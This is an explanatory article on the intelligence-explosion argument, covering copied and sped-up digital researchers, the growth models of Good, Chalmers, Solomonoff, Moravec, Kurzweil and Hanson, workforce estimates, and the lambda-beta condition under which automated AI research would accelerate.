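# Copied, sped-up and self-improving minds: the intelligence-explosion argument and the physical limits on it

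## The argument in outline

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that starts when AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades few academics took it up. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

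The argument starts from a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs as software. This could be an AI model or an emulation of a human brain, which is a simulation close enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour. In outline:

1. A digital mind can do research as well as a skilled human researcher.
2. Whoever has one such mind can copy it, and can run as many copies as the available computers allow.
3. The same mind can run faster than a human brain.
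4. The copies can work on building better digital minds, and the better minds can carry on with the same work.
5. Therefore progress accelerates.
6. Physical limits eventually end the acceleration.

A digital mind could almost certainly be copied, since it consists of code and data, which anyone with access can duplicate. It is also hard to rule out that it could run faster than a brain, though how much faster is an engineering question. Almost everyone accepts that the growth must eventually end. Even the philosopher David Chalmers, who takes the argument very seriously, grants in *The Singularity* (2010) that relativity and quantum mechanics, or just a finite supply of energy, would stop it from going on for ever.

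The main dispute was long over whether a machine could match a human researcher at all. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought, and John Searle argued that a perfect imitation might still lack a mind. Chalmers answers Searle by measuring intelligence purely by what a system does, since a machine with the output of a great scientist would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The dispute is now largely empirical. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems at Anthropic did 1% of the company's research and development work on their own in March 2026, with only broad human oversight, and 26% by August.

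Most of the serious disagreement is about whether an intelligence explosion follows from the ability to copy minds and speed them up. Suppose a laboratory adds a hundred thousand digital researchers to its hundred human ones. Progress jumps, but whether it then keeps speeding up depends on whether each improvement adds more to the laboratory's research capacity than to the difficulty of finding the next one. The ability to copy researchers or run them faster does not establish that this condition holds.

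### From Turing to Chalmers

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, expected thinking machines to soon surpass human powers. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described the mechanism that later writers took up. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

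Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His prediction that it would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better, since today's leading AI models are artificial neural networks.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that once greater-than-human minds drove progress, they would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called a human-level mind running very fast weakly superhuman, and distinguished it from a mind that is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. On this view,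 copies and speed give more research of the existing quality, and the larger claims also require researchers to build better minds.

Chalmers split the argument into premises that can be disputed separately. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he calls AI+, will follow soon afterwards. The third is that soon after AI+ there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the next step.

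Chalmers argues by induction for the step from AI+ to AI++. If every generation can build a successor that is better by at least some fixed ratio, then enough generations will reach any given level of intelligence. This relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and simple arithmetic shows why. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, forty-nine generations give more than a hundredfold gain. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even though every generation is better than the last.

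Chalmers finds the thesis plausible and supports it with a comparison. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing's ability led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one exceptional designer in a field so new that the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Research in more mature fields points the other way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite findings that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to sustain steady growth. They conclude that Good's "unquestionably" does not follow from his premises, because improvements may get harder to find too quickly or a scarce input may hold up the whole process.

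Chalmers himself expected the likeliest obstacle to be motivation. People might choose not to build the next generation, or the machines might.

### Emulated brains and AI models

In older discussions, a "cloned mind" usually meant an emulated brain. If one brilliant physicist's brain were scanned and the scan run on a thousand computers, there would be a thousand brilliant physicists. Now the phrase mostly fits many copies of one AI model running at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once such models reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

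The argument about copying is the same in both cases, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* treats them together because what matters for growth is that "mental capital" becomes copyable. Each human expert takes decades to train. A digital mind has to be trained only once, after which another expert costs only as much as the computer it runs on.

The route from many minds to more intelligent ones is shorter for AI models than for emulated brains. Chalmers points out that brain emulation is not obviously an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Past a certain point, improving an emulation makes it more faithful to the original brain but no more intelligent. Emulated researchers could still speed up progress, but to go beyond human intelligence they would have to modify themselves or invent some other kind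 of AI. Machine learning looks extendible because a better learning algorithm or longer training is likely to produce a better system.

### Shapes of growth

"Accelerating" growth can mean that the yearly gains are rising or that the percentage growth rate is rising. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the yearly gains rise while the percentage rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate rises too, and this is what the intelligence-explosion literature normally means by acceleration. An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling.

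In the table, every quantity starts at 1. The linear one adds 1 every year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The super-exponential one multiplies by 2 in the first year, by 3 in the second, by 4 in the third, and so on. The S-curve grows at almost the same rate as the exponential at first but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
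| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 72 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 | 91 |

After two years the exponential has reached 4 and the S-curve 3.9, too close to tell apart with realistic measurements. A ceiling is therefore hard to detect from early data. The S-curve makes its largest yearly gain between years 6 and 7, around the halfway mark. Towards the end, the gap to the ceiling decays exponentially, roughly halving each year.

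The percentage growth rate of this S-curve falls from the first year, so no part of the curve is super-exponential. The argument predicts a different S-curve, in which the percentage growth rate rises for a time before it falls. The philosopher Toby Ord sketches one version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In his version, progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. It becomes super-exponential while AI takes over the work and shortens each round of improvement, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off.

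The shape of AI progress also depends on the unit of measurement, so calling it linear or exponential means very little without naming the unit. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

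### Faster, self-sustaining, infinite

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones. The research organisation METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, found that some people apply the phrase to any feedback of this kind, others only to feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and others only to growth that is fully autonomous. Ord uses it in the broad sense, which has the advantage of leaving open whether progress accelerates. The confusion arises from three separate claims that people often conflate.

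The most modest claim is that progress gets faster. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency every year, and a new research assistant lets the laboratory do everything in half the time. If nothing else changes, the software's efficiency will then double every six months. The pace has risen once, and growth is still exponential. Evidence that AI makes researchers more productive directly supports this claim, but doesn't by itself support any stronger one.

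A much stronger claim is that progress keeps accelerating without further outside help. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their test is whether the growth rate still rises as the technology improves when human labour and the computing power used for training are held fixed. We cannot tell by simply extrapolating past progress in AI, because companies were adding hardware and staff the whole time. Even a fully automated laboratory could slow down year after year if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than its digital researchers improved. Self-sustaining acceleration could also be short-lived, since the strength of the feedback may change as the technology advances.

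Cunningham and colleagues judge from a rough calculation that the feedback was not yet strong enough in 2026, though it appeared to be strengthening. According to METR's note on the same work, the researchers could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The most extreme claim is that progress reaches infinity by a finite date, an event mathematicians call a singularity. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, gave the classic illustration in 1985. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years and that AI systems running on them take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, and by then there have been infinitely many doublings.

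Sandberg, who lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, notes that few if any people find one of them, infinite progress, plausible. Ord treats the date at which a model predicts infinite progress as physicists treat singularities in their own models, as a sign of where the model must break down and some neglected factor must take over. Progress can also accelerate without becoming infinite at any date. The super-exponential column in the table passes 39 million in year 10 and remains finite in every year after that.

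The term "intelligence explosion" has more than one meaning, which makes it easy to attack the wrong claim. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress in months. A reader can reasonably reject the first claim and accept the second. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. But showing that infinite growth is impossible does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration. If AI capabilities rose a thousandfold in a few months and then stopped at a physical limit, they would remain finite, but those months would still contain years of progress at the earlier pace.

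## Copying minds and running them faster

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished training one already has enough computers to run many copies. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about as much computation as the model would use in 3,400 years of work at human thinking speed. That was enough to run 3,400 copies for a year. For a leading model of 2030, Steinhardt forecast 1.8 million years of work.

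New human staff also need time to learn how a laboratory works. A company could teach one digital researcher about its code and past experiments and then make copies that already have that knowledge, as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner points out in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

The copies can go on learning together. Because they all have the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a developer can average the adjustments from each copy's experience and apply the result to every copy. Human colleagues can pass on what they have learned only by talking, writing or demonstrating. Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, calculated that a million copies learning at human speed would gather about 2,500 years of experience a day. Much of that experience would probably be repetitive,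 though, because copies doing similar jobs would meet the same problems.

### How many digital researchers

Chan and colleagues base their estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on a short division. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, or 10 trillion. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat this as one researcher's working day:

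10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That makes 20 million. They allow for a tenfold error either way in the number of tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need about as much computing power per token as the models of 2026. If it needed ten times as much, the 20 million would shrink to 2 million. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. The 500,000 tokens are what models used in those runs, and an expert-level model might need more or fewer to match a good researcher's day of work.

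The computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of how fast better software reduces it. The result implies that each year the same computers can run about 2.5 times as many equally capable copies as the year before. But the most capable new models often need more computation than their predecessors, so the first expert-level model could still take a lot of computation to run.

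Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla used the same method in an earlier estimate, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). They put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted tokens into human work in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second used the number of tokens OpenAI's model GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. That was between 100,000 and 1 million, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens in an eight-hour day. Combining the two gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

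Aschenbrenner forecast 100 million digital researchers for 2027. He expected a leading developer to have enough computers to generate about a trillion tokens an hour, and he set half of them aside for experiments. He assumed a person thinks at only 100 tokens a minute. His researchers work day and night, so the same calculation gives the equivalent of about 250 million people working eight-hour days.

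| Basis for the conversion | Tokens a day | Tokens per eight-hour day of human work | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research runs | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Thinking at 100 tokens a minute (forecast for 2027) | 12 trillion | 48,000 | 250 million |

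The daily token counts differ by less than a factor of two. Almost all the disagreement is about how many tokens a model needs to do a person's daily work, and those estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. With Chan and colleagues' conversion, Aschenbrenner's 12 trillion tokens would give 24 million researchers, close to their own figure. Conversions based on thinking speed are weaker because they assume that a model gets as much done per token as a person does. Conversions based on tasks avoid that assumption but cover only work that models can already do.

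Denain and colleagues get a much lower figure, about 100,000 workers, by dividing the computing power that OpenAI uses to run its models by the power of a human brain. They assume that a brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which is a common but very uncertain estimate. Even 100,000 workers is ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which they put at around 10,000. So if models can do the whole of a researcher's job, the research workforce would grow many times over on any of these estimates.

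### More researchers or faster ones

Economists usually describe the benefit of extra research labour with a power law. If labour rises by a factor of L, progress becomes L^λ times as fast. The exponent lambda (λ) measures how strongly progress responds to more labour at one time. With lambda at 1, a thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Lambda falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. With lambda at 0.5, a thousand times the labour makes progress only √1000, or about 32, times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a lambda of 0.75, which would give about 178 times. Researchers disagree about the right value for AI research.

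Running the same researchers a thousand times faster, unlike copying them, doesn't lead them to duplicate more work. Their number stays the same, and each can still read the others' results before taking the next step. They can do a thousand days' work in one day, as long as they don't have to wait for experiments or anything else that still runs at its old speed.

Suppose a project takes one researcher a hundred weeks. Ten of those weeks go to steps that each depend on the one before, and the researcher could divide the rest among any number of colleagues. A thousand copies would finish in slightly over ten weeks, and a million copies would be barely faster. One researcher thinking a thousand times faster would finish in about 17 hours.

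A developer with a fixed stock of computers has to choose between running more copies of a model and running each copy faster. A language model produces tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. To speed up a single copy, the developer can spread the calculation for each token over more chips, but the chips then spend more of their time fetching and exchanging data. Steinhardt estimated that a developer can exchange k³ copies for one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, the developer gives up 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast, so total output falls to a fifth. Aschenbrenner used this rule to suggest that a developer in 2027 could run about a million automated researchers at a hundred times human speed.

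The exchange speeds up progress only if lambda is below two thirds, because having k³ times fewer researchers slows progress by a factor of k^(3λ), while the extra speed multiplies it by k². With k at 5 and lambda at 0.5, progress more than doubles even though the computers produce only a fifth as much text. With lambda at 0.75, progress falls by about a third. A laboratory should therefore choose more speed if its researchers get in each other's way, and more copies if its work divides easily.

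Customers can already pay for a faster model. When Anthropic launched a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation says the model is the same and no more or less intelligent. Under Steinhardt's rule, that speed-up should raise the cost per token by only about 60%. The sixfold price may include a large profit margin, or speed may be harder to get than the rule suggests, or both.

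The exchange probably gets worse at high speeds, for physical reasons. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) works out the cheapest way to reach any given speed, taking into account how fast chips calculate, how fast they read data from memory, and the delays when they communicate. Adding chips divides up the calculation but does not remove the communication delays, so beyond some point a single copy can run faster only with better hardware or software.

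### How many can work at once

A power law with a fixed lambda implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. He imagines a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

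Trammell proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at any moment. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning everything that helps people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. A simulator that let engineers test a thousand changes to the factory at once would raise the limit, as would better software for managing teams of AI agents.

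Such a limit could matter a great deal for the workforce estimates. Suppose a laboratory goes from 1,000 researchers to 20 million, and lambda is 0.5. Under the power law, progress becomes about 141 times as fast. If the laboratory's tools allow only 100,000 researchers to work usefully at once, the speedup is only 10 times, and the other 19.9 million contribute nothing until the tools improve.

One reason for the limit is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones. The other is that a million researchers have to coordinate so that they avoid repeating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and spread out sensibly over the promising directions. Trammell expects digital researchers to be much better at this than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Switching from human to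 digital researchers might therefore raise the limit a lot, but only once. Raising it again would take further research, which is subject to the same limits.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of digital researchers, the result is the same as in the standard models. If it falls behind the number of researchers but still improves faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

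We can't tell much from past data about which of these is most likely. Trammell thinks that fields have usually been short of researchers and seldom short of ways to use them, so the limit would rarely have shown up. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, and seeing when extra agents stop helping within a fixed period. He still expects automated research to bring a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual evidence for one, especially for its timing, is incomplete. He doesn't claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion.

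*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the milder possibility that a fast-growing population of AI researchers would do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is increasingly hard to divide. Lambda would then fall as the population grew, even without a strict limit on how many researchers could contribute.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits of repeated runs diminish quickly. *Does AI speed up research?* (2026) suggests that in March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but that running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth. According to the newsletter, the agents can find only the easier improvements, so more runs don't help once those have been found. Models have improved a great deal since March, and a more capable model can find harder improvements, but that benefit comes from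 better minds rather than more copies.

### A million copies of one researcher

Copies of the same mind also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of noticing the idea that solves a problem. If a hundred researchers have independent chances, at least one will almost certainly notice it. If they are so alike that they all notice it or all miss it, the chance stays at 10%.

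Trammell calls this a severe limitation of today's AI models. He writes that even if every copy of a model were as intelligent as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein and Bohr disagreed for decades about what the theory meant, and a hundred Einsteins might have had nobody to argue Bohr's side.

The problem is probably easier to solve for AI models than for emulated people. Trammell expects that developers will be able to train copies in different directions and eventually build teams more varied than human ones. Training them differently would lose some of the advantages of copying, because copies that have learned different things can't share every adjustment to their parameters as easily.

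A separate objection is that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, as Chan and colleagues note. A million people who can't follow a proof won't find the error in it. If that is right, the estimates of 20 million researchers overstate what copying would achieve unless the model being copied is already excellent. But the same point makes improvements in quality more valuable. In standard models, doubling software quality has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. If one brilliant researcher can do what a million ordinary ones can't, a better AI model could add far more than that.

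### An economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how copying minds could affect an economy even if nobody ever built a mind better than a human one. He assumed that scientists learn to emulate brains before they learn to design intelligent machines. The emulated people, whom he called uploads, don't need to grow up or train before they start work, so their population could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them, provided that someone was willing to pay.

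In Hanson's main example, an uploaded contract lawyer considers whether to let someone copy her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its hardware. She agrees to further copies for the same reason. The growing supply of lawyers pushes wages down until they approach the lowest amount that any such upload will accept. By then a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of her. A few willing uploads are enough to cause this, even if most refuse to make copies. He noted that copies might do worse in creative work because they think alike, but that offering clients many identical workers could be an advantage in a trade like contract law.

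Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) develops the idea into a book-length scenario in which an employer can train one emulation to do a job and copy it a million times, and the world economy might double every few weeks. According to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, most emulations in the book earn barely enough to pay for their electricity and hardware, and must pay more to run faster. The rapid growth depends on making more computers as well as more copies. In an ordinary economy, a factory owner who keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to use them. If workers are software, factories can also make the hardware that the workers run on.

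Hanson predicts much of the emulations' social behaviour from how humans behave in similar situations. In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan objected on the website Econlib that this doesn't fit with Hanson's assumption that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Employers might pick humble workaholics with little personal life, who would behave very differently from the average human. The objection affects Hanson's picture of daily life more than his case for fast growth, since an economy of workaholics would presumably grow at least as fast.

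### Inside and outside a faster society

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), pointed out that a speed-up looks different depending on where the observer is. If a whole simulated world, including the society of digital minds living in it, started running a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice nothing, because their thoughts, conversations and clocks would all speed up together, but an outside observer would see them live through a thousand years in one year.

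Sped-up minds would notice a change only in their dealings with the outside world. If they ran a thousand times faster than ours, a delivery that takes a day would seem to take almost three years. Hanson had similarly observed that fast uploads would find ordinary computers slow and the Earth very large, because messages would seem to take so long to cross it.

The designers in Solomonoff's sequence of ever-shorter doublings think twice as fast after each doubling of computer speed, so every doubling takes them two years of their own time. They would experience steady exponential progress without end, while people outside would see all of it happen within four years. For this reason Hutter distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. The members of the faster society do far more research per calendar year, but none of them has become more intelligent.

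## When self-improvement speeds itself up

A laboratory that copies its digital researchers or runs them faster speeds up research once. Self-improvement could speed it up repeatedly, because each discovery lets the same computers run more researchers, or run them faster, so the next discovery comes sooner. Human researchers wrote equations for this loop decades before anyone could try it.

### Computers that design faster computers

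The series in which doublings take two years, then one year, then six months is a simplified version of Solomonoff's argument. Chalmers quotes it from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more gradual model. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that a research community twice as large would halve it every two. In his model, a funder spends a fixed sum each year on computers to run AI researchers, which join the human ones. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum adds more researchers each year, and the larger community lowers the cost of computing faster.

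He wrote this as two equations, where c is the size of the community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending. Both c and x start at 1.

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the number of AI researchers that the year's money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community, and the constant 0.173 makes the price halve every four years when c is 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys enough AI researchers to match the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Any spending at all eventually takes c to infinity, and cutting the spending a hundredfold delays this by only about 17 years.

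Most of the growth comes very late. In the 11-year case, the equations imply that the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, about one more year to grow tenfold again, and about five weeks to do it a third time. Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations had stopped being valid, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also knew that the result depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, which had happened only because engineers kept inventing new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. His belief that they would discover more was "a faith based on performance of the past".

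In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tested how far he could weaken this kind of assumption. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, because improvements in algorithms, processor layouts and circuits multiply one another's benefits. In this model, a constant number of human researchers produces exponential progress, but if the computers do the research themselves, their speed goes to infinity at a finite date.

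Moravec decided this was too optimistic. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He found that if computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, progress is exponential and the infinity disappears. But if the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and the infinity returns.

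The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation that never reaches infinity. In its simplest form it is

dA/dt = kA log A

where A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The logarithm makes the percentage growth rate rise, but slowly. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil justified the logarithm by comparing knowledge to a network. When the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user but not twice as useful, so he took its value to each user to rise with the logarithm of the number of users. He also thought the historical data fitted, since computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was doubling every year by 2005.

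Ord applies a version of the argument to research. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord thinks this is possible but fragile, because any tendency to duplicate work or run out of easy ideas could outweigh the logarithmic gain.

Kurzweil also derived the double exponential by assuming that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg finds it unclear why these resources would not respond to progress, and notes that if they did, the infinity would return. Kurzweil rejected an infinity mainly because matter and energy are finite, but this is hardly a reason to prefer his curve, which would hit a finite limit almost as soon as a curve heading for infinity. If a double exponential and an ordinary exponential start out growing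 at the same rate, the double exponential will have grown by a factor of about 10⁶⁴ by the time the ordinary one has grown 150-fold.

### The condition for acceleration

Recent papers start from an equation that economists use for innovation. It relates software quality, A, to the amount of research labour, E:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

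More labour raises the growth rate, and lambda (λ) measures by how much. Better software lowers the growth rate because the easiest improvements have already been made, and beta (β) measures how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find. If lambda and beta are both 1, a laboratory that has doubled the quality of its software needs twice as many researchers to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. In the theory that the economist Charles Jones built on this equation in 1995, technology grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does too.

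While humans do the research, E depends on how many people the laboratory hires, but once AI systems do all of it, E depends on A. If A measures how efficiently a model of fixed ability runs, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many digital researchers, so E doubles too. Chan and colleagues point out that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

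With E proportional to A, the growth rate becomes

growth rate = constant × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if lambda is greater than beta, that is, if their ratio r (lambda/beta) is above 1. If lambda is 0.75, for example, every doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 19% when beta is 0.5 and lowers it by about 16% when beta is 1. Solomonoff's model corresponds to a lambda of 1 and a beta of 0, since he assumed that the hundredth halving of cost would need no more research than the first, so even a very small budget led to an explosion.

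The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is reasonable for efficiency improvements, but less secure for improvements that make models more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that these also raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable. If doubling A instead made the workforce four times as productive, progress would accelerate whenever 2λ was greater than β, a much easier condition to meet.

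Ord prefers to call the result a "labour explosion" because the equation can work entirely through efficiency. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more. The bound holds only if AI can do all the research and nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slows the research.

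### Three kinds of growth

Substituting E into the original equation gives

dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β

If A starts at 1, the solution is

A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

except when p is exactly 1, when it is A = e^(kt). The table shows five cases, all with k equal to 1 per year, so that they start out growing at the same rate.

| p | A after t years | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Infinite after |
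|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | twice as long | never |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.41 times as long | never |
| 1 | e^t | the same | never |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 0.71 times as long | 2 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | half as long | 1 year |

When p is below 1, progress slows in percentage terms but never stops. With p at 0.5, the absolute gain each year even keeps growing. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the times add up to a finite total, as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … does.

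Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any power p above 1 gives a singularity, but it can be very far away. If p is 1.01 and software quality starts out doubling every 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after about 54 years. The growth rate takes 27 years to double, and by then software quality has risen by a factor of about 10³⁰. Some physical limit would surely have intervened long before that. In practice, growth with a p of 1.01 is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

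There is a general test for a singularity that also covers equations like Kurzweil's. Write the equation as dA/dt = f(A). A small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

provided that f(A) stays positive all the way. If T is finite, the curve has a singularity at that time, and if T is infinite it has none. For kA^p starting at 1, T is 1/(k(p − 1)) when p is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

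With Kurzweil's equation, successive doublings take times roughly in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These times keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity in a finite time. Squaring the logarithm changes the proportions to 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, so the curve reaches a singularity in a finite time.

In an example from Ord, an AI system's measured ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. An observer who assumed the power-law equation would conclude that a singularity was coming, because in that equation all super-exponential growth leads to one. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, ability stays finite at every date. It would still grow about 300-fold in the first year, which is fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion on most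 definitions.

The integral runs over every level of A up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot settle whether a singularity lies ahead. But nobody expects the real process to reach infinity. How much progress speeds up before it reaches its ceiling matters more, and that depends on the numbers.

### A tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues calculate how long a fully automated laboratory would take to reach ten times today's rate of progress. They use a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research.

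1. Lambda minus beta is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long as the one before.
3. For growth to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, because 1.31^8.5 is about 10.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how fast software has recently been improving the efficiency of training.
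5. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

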